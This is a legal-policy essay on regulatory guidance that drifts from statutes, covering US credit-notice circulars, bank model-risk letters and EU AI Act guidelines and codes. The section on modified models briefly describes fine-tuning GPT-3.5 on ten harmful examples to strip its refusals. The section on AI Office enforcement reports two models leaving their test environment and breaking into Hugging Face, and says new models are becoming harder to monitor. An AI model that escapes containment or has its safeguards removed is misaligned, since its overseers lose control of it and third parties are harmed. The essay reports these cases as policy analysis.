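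A lender could object that its model scores purchasing history as one factor, and that the type of shop only explains how that factor counted against the customer. The official interpretations do not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The Bureau could answer with an example from an appendix to Regulation B, under which a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". A court could accept either reading. The Bureau chose the more demanding one but hedged it with the word "likely", so the circular widened the duty only slightly, if at all.

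On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents, some dating back to 2011. The notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gave three reasons. The Bureau now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, so it had less need for guidance. And companies had no strong claim to rely on texts they knew were not binding.

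In the notice, the CFPB also said it had often adopted readings inconsistent with the statutes. Its clearest example was a 2023 opinion that large banks would probably break the law if they charged customers a fee for information about their accounts. The statute only requires banks to answer such requests in a timely way and does not mention fees. The CFPB made no comparable criticism of the circulars on algorithms. It withdrew the guidance first, planned to review each text afterwards, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

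Withdrawing everything at once also removed guidance that had helped companies, such as the Bureau's policy on no-action letters and a 2020 statement that eased the rules on international money transfers during the pandemic. The withdrawn documents also include a 2013 bulletin on car loans that Congress had already overturned in 2018.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises consumers' lawyers, points out that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations. A lender that uses a machine-learning model to refuse credit must therefore still give the applicant specific reasons. Applicants can sue under the Act, other federal agencies supervise many lenders, and state attorneys general have some enforcement powers. The NCLC expects courts to keep using the reasoning in withdrawn documents where they find it persuasive, and notes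 that a later director could restore the circulars as easily as the acting director removed them. But the Bureau was the main federal enforcer for large lenders, so if it brings fewer cases, a lender that sends vague notices runs less risk than it did in 2023.

### From statistical models to machine learning

Banks use models to approve loans, value investments and calculate how much capital they need. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR letter 11-7, asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them and review each one periodically. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

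The 2011 letter, SR 11-7, was written mainly with statistical models in mind, but it defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A machine-learning system that turns a loan application into a probability of default fits that definition. As banks adopted such systems, the letter came to cover them without any change to its text, which is close to policy drift. Lael Brainard, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, confirmed this broad reading of the letter in a 2018 speech that named it as guidance relevant to AI. Examiners could then ask a bank to validate a neural network much as it would validate a regression with ten variables.

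SR 11-7 was already broad when it dealt only with statistical models. A court could easily find it unsound for a bank to lend billions on the basis of an untested model, but it would be much harder to find a bank unsound because one minor model had missed its annual review. Yet the Federal Reserve had written that "all banks should ensure" that their internal policies matched the letter. The GAO quoted this sentence in 2019 when it concluded that SR 11-7, too, was a rule that the Federal Reserve should have sent to Congress. Congress did not overturn the letter, and banks kept following it. As late as 2025, the OCC found it necessary to tell small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

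The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new letter, SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mostly describes "sound practice" instead of listing what banks should do. It also gives banks more flexibility in validating complex models. When checking a model's theory is impractical, a bank may compare the model's results with those of other models or measure how interpretable the model is.

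According to the new letter, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already made this promise in binding rules in 2021. A footnote adds that they may still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. The promise would therefore do little to protect a bank that ignores the guidance and loses money because of a faulty model.

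Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a large bank has to work out which of its systems are covered.

| System | Within the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that adds up loan balances | No, because it only does simple arithmetic |
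| Statistical model that predicts defaults | Yes |
| Machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud | Yes |
| Language model that drafts replies to customers | No, because it is generative |
| AI agent that collects an applicant's documents and recommends a decision | No, because it is agentic |

The exclusion does not exempt these systems from supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that they remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, and the duty to avoid unsound practices applies to them as it does to all of a bank's activities. The agencies have therefore left banks without specific guidance on the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict, but they have not narrowed the law. There is a case for waiting, since methods for checking a numerical forecast do not transfer easily to a system that writes free text. The OCC announced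 in its own notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Without waiting for the answers, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC (2026) has also drawn up a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in everyday work such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. The framework extends model risk management and covers agentic systems, so it applies ideas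 from the model guidance to systems that the April letter left out. A bank that knows what an examiner will ask has good reason to prepare the expected answers, even if no guideline requires them.

Opinions differ on whether this is enough. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use tools they already have. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to act. Law360 reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

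### How the American cases ended

| Guidance | Form of drift | What ended it | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 | Widening: a full-value liability that accounting standards did not require | Staff withdrew it after a change of president | 2 years 10 months |
| CFPB Circular 2022-03 | None | Mass withdrawal, with no finding against it | Almost 3 years |
| CFPB Circular 2023-03 | At most slight widening, on how detailed reasons must be | The same mass withdrawal | 20 months |
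| SR 11-7 | Widening: detailed steps under a very general statute, later applied to machine learning | The agencies replaced it | 15 years |

No court ended any of these texts by comparing it with the statute, as the Court of Justice did with the Dutch guidance on commercial interests. How far each text departed from the law also does little to explain how long it lasted. The accounting bulletin and SR 11-7 both widened companies' duties, but the bulletin threatened a business that banks wanted to enter and had determined opponents in Congress. SR 11-7 called for work that large banks had probably made routine long before 2026. The circular that added nothing to the law disappeared together with texts that arguably contradicted the law.

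European guidelines are harder to remove this way. The heads of the national supervisors adopt them by qualified majority, so a new government in one member state cannot withdraw them. It can at most influence its own supervisor, which would then have to explain publicly why it no longer complies.

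## Guidelines, codes of practice and FAQs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and courts have had little time to interpret them, so for now any departure in the guidance has to be found by comparing it with the Act's text. The European Commission has issued guidelines on prohibited practices, on the definition of an AI system and on general-purpose models, as well as draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Independent experts have drafted two codes of practice, and the Commission's websites carry FAQs on most of these subjects.

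### Which models are general-purpose

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. The Commission set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for treating a model as general-purpose. Legislators had used a different measure in recital 98 of the Act, under which a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The Commission presents its threshold as equivalent, since 10^23 FLOP is "typically used" to train a billion-parameter model on large datasets.

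The two numbers can give different answers. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold only if its developer uses this many tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or 17 trillion

The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023, has 7 billion parameters. Training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The model can write essays, answer questions and produce simple code, and it easily meets the description in recital 98, but its training compute falls below the Commission's threshold. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which would have included the model.

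Raising the threshold tenfold made the guidelines narrower than the recital. This may not be drift, because the Commission accepts that a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose, and a recital is not operative law. But companies and officials may forget the exception. On a summary page, the Commission writes that a model "is considered to be" general-purpose if it passes the threshold and generates language, images or video, while in its FAQ it stresses that this is "not an absolute rule". The threshold still covers many models. By July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

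### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, for instance on legal documents. Under Article 3(3), a provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The Act has no rule on when further training amounts to developing a new model. Recital 109 adds only that someone who modifies a model should have duties "limited to that modification or fine-tuning".

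In the guidelines, the Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

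Developers often keep their training compute secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold for a modifier who cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Training compute of the original | Does the modifier know it? | Threshold for the modification | Does 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP make the modifier a provider? |
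|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | Yes | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | 1.7 × 10^26 | No |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

In the first two rows, the company does the same work on the same model, but the threshold is 60 times lower if it does not know the original compute. This gives modifiers a reason to look for a credible estimate. The fallback is also easy to misread. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the fallback figures as if they applied to every modification. A reader of that summary would conclude that 10^23 FLOP of further training on the model in the first row makes the modifier a provider, although the guidelines set the threshold at 20 times that amount.

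A court could read the Act in at least three ways when deciding whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. On the first reading, which fits recital 109 best, anyone who fine-tunes a model and releases it under their own name is a provider with limited duties. On the second, which is the Commission's stated test, only someone who makes a significant change becomes a provider. On the third, a modifier becomes a provider only by retraining the model on something like the original scale, which is the practical effect of the one-third criterion.

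Compute is a particularly poor measure of changes in systemic risk. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with requests it had been trained to refuse. Someone who did this to a powerful open model would use a negligible fraction of the original compute but might still increase the risk significantly. Under the guidelines the Commission could treat that person as a provider, since the threshold of one third of the original compute is only indicative. In the FAQ, however, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed that threshold. If companies can rely on that sentence, the FAQ narrows the Act and departs from the guidelines it summarises.

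The FAQ also simplifies the duties of those who significantly modify a model. The Commission writes that it "further limits" these duties to documenting the changes and new training data, but the limit comes from the legislators' recital, not from the Commission. And as artificialintelligenceact.eu points out, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

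The criterion applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission treats the developer's own later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The developer therefore updates its existing documentation, while another company doing the same training would have to start its own documentation as a new provider.

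### Other additions for model providers

The Commission has also read some duties more broadly than the articles suggest. Under the articles, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The Commission's FAQ also includes models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential for a product or service it offers to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that does not release its strongest model but uses it to run a public chatbot's safety checks could therefore have duties for that model as well as the chatbot's. The FAQ takes this wording almost directly from recital 97, so the legislators evidently wanted this result. A court would have to decide whether a recital can extend the meaning of "supply" to internal use.

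Article 53(2) is a similar case. It exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties if a free and open-source licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes its parameters and other information. The Commission adds that there must be no "monetisation", a condition found in recital 103, which concerns open-source AI components, but not in the article. The Commission's view is defensible when a developer publishes everything but charges for access under its licence, because the developer then meets the article's conditions only on a generous reading of "free". It is harder to defend when a developer gives the model away and earns money in some related way.

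The Commission's guidelines most clearly widen the Act's definition of a provider when a developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that this developer is not responsible for a model that someone else brings there. The Commission instead treats the company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and that company has done neither. The Commission's reading prevents a model from reaching Europeans without a responsible provider, but it gives the integrator duties that the definition does not support.

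### AI systems, emotions and high-risk uses

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The definition, in Article 3(1), depends on whether a machine "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Commission excluded several kinds of simple software, including systems that predict future values from a past average. It also excluded some uses of linear and logistic regression. It conceded that these methods can infer, but said that these uses do not go beyond "basic data processing", a phrase from recital 12.

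Logistic regression turns facts about a person into a probability, and banks have used it for decades to estimate whether a borrower will default. The method derives the weight of each fact from past loans, so the bank does not set the weights by hand. That looks like learning, which recital 12 lists as a characteristic of AI. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a bank's scorecard is not an AI system, the bank does not have the high-risk duties, even though the applicant faces the same decision as at a bank with a newer model.

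The passage could mean that regression as such is outside the Act, or only that software is outside the Act if it uses such methods to speed up other calculations. On the first reading, the Commission would be narrowing the Act by excluding systems that pass the article's own test, while the second would be ordinary interpretation. A bank that wants to avoid the high-risk rules has a reason to prefer the first.

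The guidelines on prohibited practices, also from February 2025, contain a clearer limit. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. On this reading, an employer may run software that infers anger from the wording of staff emails. The ban does not mention biometric data, but recital 44 and the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system do. A court could accept the Commission's reading, though employees who read only the article would expect more protection.

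The European Commission has so far published only a draft of its guidance on high-risk systems, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026). The draft covers AI in regulated products and in the uses the Act lists, such as hiring. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to give practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them.

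The Commission's examples of high-risk and exempt systems will probably matter more to companies than the general principles, but the Act limits which systems the examples can treat as exempt. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that converts CVs into a standard format could therefore be exempt. Software that ranks applicants by their expected performance profiles them, so an example that classed it as exempt would contradict the Act's wording.

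Legislators have since rewritten the definition of a "safety component", so any passage in the draft that relied on the old definition needs revision. They also gave the Commission more time by postponing the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### What the Code of Practice offers its signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

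The Code carries no presumption of conformity, because under Articles 53 and 55 only a harmonised standard "grants" one. If the AI Office doubted the copyright policy of a provider that had followed a harmonised standard on the subject, it would have to show why following the standard was not sufficient. A provider that had followed the Code could point to its commitments, but the Office would not have to assume at the outset that they satisfy the Act.

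Signing a code of practice still has practical value. The Commission says in the guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Under Article 101, it must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not guarantee a lower fine, and a company that signed and then ignored its commitments might be worse off for having made them.

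The guidelines put some pressure on companies that refuse to sign the Code. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the Code. It adds that they may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. A company that refuses to sign therefore still has to account for how its measures differ from the Code, much as a listed company does under a comply-or-explain rule.

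### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

When Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Two measures in the safety chapter show how valid this objection is.

Under Measure 8.1, providers divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify who should do what inside the company. Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how to do so. Dividing responsibilities is therefore a reasonable way to meet the duty, but the Act does not require four roles. A small developer whose chief executive handles most of them could comply with Article 55 without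 following the measure.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on 28 October, examines how to interpret the Code's commitment on responsibilities, resources and "healthy risk culture". It applies the methods that lawyers use for statutes, including literal meaning, context and purpose, and ends with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A company that uses the checklist is following guidance on a voluntary code about a three-word statutory duty, "assess and mitigate". Each step from the statute to the checklist may be sensible, but theGPAI checklist is far removed from the statute's wording.

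The second measure, Measure 3.2 on model evaluations, and its appendix normally require signatories to have qualified independent outsiders test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Signatories may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Recital 114 allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

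Meta has a good argument on external testing, because the Code's measure goes further than the Act. The recital leaves open who does the testing, while the Code makes external testing the default. A court might find internal tests inadequate for an especially dangerous model, but it could hardly hold that every provider must hire external testers.

Nobody has to sign the Code, so this excess harms Meta only if the AI Office treats the Code as the minimum. A provider with a capable internal testing team should be able to show that its own evaluations satisfy Article 55. If the Office accepts such evidence in practice, the measure is demanding but optional. But a provider gains little by refusing to sign if the Office asks it to justify every difference from the Code.

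Some members of the European Parliament had the opposite complaint. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of them, including some who had negotiated the Act, accused the Commission of allowing late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. Axel Voss, a member of the group, wrote that the Code narrowed the Act's scope. Both sides can be right, because the Code could require too much external testing and too little in other areas. The parliamentarians' best evidence is a short exception about electricity.

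### The energy-data exception

During the negotiations on the Act, officials struggled to draft a legal duty covering the electricity used to train large models. Irina Orssich, who heads the Commission's work on AI policy, said in 2024 that the effect on energy use had been "hardly possible to measure" (Euronews, 2024). The legislators settled on a modest requirement in Article 53(1)(a), which obliges providers to keep technical documentation containing at least the information listed in Annex XI, including the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. If the consumption is unknown, providers may base the figure on the computational resources used. They do not have to publish it, but must give it to the AI Office on request.

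The Code's transparency chapter includes a form for this documentation. The form also covers energy consumption, but makes an exception for providers who lack "critical information from a compute or hardware provider" (Green Software Foundation quotes this wording with slight variation). Many developers rent chips from cloud companies and never see the electricity bill, so the exception could apply widely.

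An estimate is usually possible without the bill. Suppose a provider used 10^25 FLOP to train a model on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling.

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 9.7 million kilowatt-hours

If the provider knew only that the actual power draw was between 1 and 2 kilowatts, it could still estimate energy use at roughly 7 to 14 million kilowatt-hours. It has to know the compute anyway, because Annex XI requires it to document that too.

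The exception therefore narrows the Act. Legislators considered that a provider might not know its energy use, and allowed an estimate in that case. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the duty in the same way. The best defence of the Code is that an estimate needs some figure for the hardware's power use, and that the annex says the estimate "may" rest on compute. A provider with unusual chips and a secretive supplier might have no basis for an estimate. But that would justify an exception only for cases where no estimate is possible, and manufacturers publish the power ratings of most chips.

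Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected within weeks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reports that in July 2025 Lagodinsky called on the Commission to fix the problem when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission and the member states still endorsed the Code on 1 August.

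In October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exception violated the Act's binding text and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He wanted the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission had replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU.

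The Commission's reply is only partly convincing. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Act gives the Commission no power to rewrite their text. But Article 56(6), as adopted in 2024, required the AI Office and the board of member states to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which is hard to do without checking each obligation. The Commission could have endorsed the Code but stated in its assessment that providers must still estimate their energy use. It could also have asked for a corrected form, since the AI Office's duties under the Act include encouraging reviews of codes.

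The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (case 3162/2025/MIK), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to address the energy exception and explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act, but legislators abolished the approval procedure in July, making that question moot.

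Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Encouragement is mild pressure from an office that can criticise an institution and make recommendations but cannot order it to change anything.

A signatory that uses the exception has followed a code that the Commission declared adequate, so the Commission would find it awkward to fine the company for the missing figure. But the Code carries no presumption of conformity, and a court could find the documentation incomplete under Annex XI. The AI Office could avoid the problem by requesting an estimate from each provider. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has ordered a study on measuring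 the energy use and emissions of AI, and consulted on it in 2026. A common method would make it harder for a provider to argue that it cannot produce a figure.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

A second code supports Article 50, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers and users of generative AI to disclose certain uses. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (IDPC, 2026), a notice by the Maltese data protection authority, describes it as voluntary. The code drew far more support than the earlier code. Its first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

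Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Article names no technique, which leaves a code of practice much to specify. OpenAI, which signed the code, combines content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, with an invisible watermark called SynthID. The credentials can hold more information, but a screenshot removes them, while a watermark can survive one. A provider that used only one of these methods would not automatically breach the Act, but it would have to show that adding the other was not feasible or would not make the marking more reliable.

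Summaries of Article 50 can overstate its scope by leaving out exceptions. The Maltese authority writes in its notice that AI-generated text published on matters of public interest "must be clearly labelled". Under Article 50(4), this duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written report on local elections can publish it without a label, but an editor who knew only the authority's sentence would add one.

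### FAQs, the Service Desk and templates

The Commission opened the AI Act Service Desk in October 2025. Companies can send it questions, and an accompanying website, the Single Information Platform, offers FAQs and a tool for checking which duties apply. Article 62 obliges the AI Office to run such a platform but sets no procedure for the answers, whereas the rules for the European financial authorities set one. A small company without lawyers is more likely than a large one to rely on the Service Desk and less able to notice when an answer leaves something out.

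The Commission's FAQ on general-purpose models is undated, and at least one of its answers is old. In it the Commission says that it "is developing" a template for the public summary of training content, although it published that template in July 2025. Readers who know about the template can tell that this answer is old, but they cannot tell which others are. The Commission made a more serious mistake in another FAQ, where it gave the wrong deadline for older high-risk systems, but that page had a date that readers could compare with the amendment's.

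Some templates have more legal force than FAQs. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content "according to a template provided by the AI Office". In its template, the Office asks most providers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. The Act does not mention that percentage, but legislators told the Office to write the template and told providers to use it, so they left such details to the Office. A company could still argue that a particular question goes beyond a "summary", but it could not treat the template as optional.

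The Commission is now preparing another template of this kind, for certain users of high-risk AI, who must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty applies from December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027 and that users will have to complete the final version. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which lists what the assessment must contain, so it is easy to spot questions that go beyond the list and need some other justification.

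### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and restrict a model's availability. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By Mätzler's account, the Office expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or had systemic risk, to have prepared their documentation, and either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

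That last phrase matters if it accurately reflects the Office's view. The Act lets a company that stays outside the Code comply another way, and does not require it to achieve everything in the Code's chapters. For a provider of a model with systemic risk, the difference could decide whether it has to arrange external testing or an equivalent. But the words are Mätzler's, and a lawyer preparing clients for an inspection has reason to describe the regulator's expectations cautiously.

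The Office has also been dealing with safety incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines for these reports, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

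The five-day deadline clarifies the Act by giving a plausible reading of "without undue delay", but it also widens the duty to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. A break-in that causes none of these may fall outside that definition, although the Code covers it. OpenAI had accepted the broader duty by signing the Code, but a provider that had not signed could argue that it had nothing to report.

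In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions all relate to the statutory duties to assess risks, reduce them and keep models secure, so the Commission could have asked them without the Code.

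*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code, but the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code alone. They made a stronger point when they warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

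The Commission is also writing procedural rules for its investigations, which will be binding because Article 101 requires an implementing act. It opened a consultation on them in October (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If a provider's breach ended in December 2026 and the Commission took such a step in 2030, the Commission could still fine the provider in 2035. A company that left its energy figure blank because the Code allowed it could therefore wait almost a decade to learn whether this complied with the Act.

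## Who may set obligations, and who can challenge guidance

A company that doubts a guideline may wait years for a court to rule on it, and meanwhile most companies follow the regulator's reading. Critics conclude that regulators are making law without the right to do so. Barczentewicz, in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, accuses the EDPB of "quasi-legislation". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

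1. Only legislators, or bodies that they authorise to act under set procedures, may create legal obligations.
2. Some guidance creates obligations in effect.
3. Regulators issue this guidance without those procedures, and courts rarely review it.
4. Guidance of this kind therefore lacks authority.

### A mandate to explain the law

The premise about who may create obligations describes both the EU and the US fairly well. The EU treaties require legislators to settle the essential elements of a subject themselves. The Commission and US agencies can make binding rules only with power that legislators have delegated. Companies can also agree to duties by signing a contract or a code.

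Regulators reply that legislators authorised them to issue guidance. Article 70 of the GDPR and Article 96 of the AI Act provide for guidelines from the EDPB and the Commission, and Article 70 also requires the EDPB to consult interested parties where appropriate. As adopted in 2024, Article 96 listed several subjects, including prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system. The list did not include general-purpose models, but the words "in particular" before it allow guidelines on other subjects.

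These mandates show that legislators asked regulators for guidance. But a mandate to explain a law does not include a power to add to it. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act that moves the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, but neither can block a guideline, so legislators are unlikely to have meant Article 96 to give the Commission a similar power. The mandates support guidance that a court could accept as a reading of the law, but give little support to guidance that goes further.

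Regulators also point to their expertise. Members of the EDPB deal with data protection every day, and few legislators know how much computation it takes to train a capable model. Expertise is a good reason to take a regulator's reading seriously, but it does not give the regulator a right to impose duties. Specialists may also give too much weight to their own subject. Barczentewicz argues that the EDPB puts privacy and data protection above all other rights. The Dutch authority's rejected guidance on commercial interests fits this criticism, because it left companies no chance to have their interests weighed.

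### Pressure and obligation

H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. A company that follows a doubtful guideline to avoid an investigation is in a similar position, although the regulator has a legal right to investigate.

The claim that guidance creates obligations "in effect" blurs this distinction. It is usually false if it means legal obligations, because a court can reject the guidance, but often true if it means strong pressure, as Parrillo's interviews show. A principle about who may create legal obligations does not forbid pressure, so critics also need the principle that regulators may not use pressure to obtain what they have no power to order.

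*Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso, 2010) describes a 1999 case in which an American court came close to adopting this principle. The workplace safety regulator OSHA had promised to inspect workplaces less often and less intensively if they met conditions that it lacked the authority to impose directly. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, held that the benefits left employers with effectively no choice, so OSHA should have used notice and comment.

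The EU's General-Purpose AI Code resembles the OSHA programme in that signatories can expect fewer requests for information and commit to external testing that the Act does not require. But the pressure to sign is probably weaker, because a provider outside the Code can still demonstrate compliance by other means. If the AI Office in practice accepted only measures that match the Code, the two cases would be much more alike.

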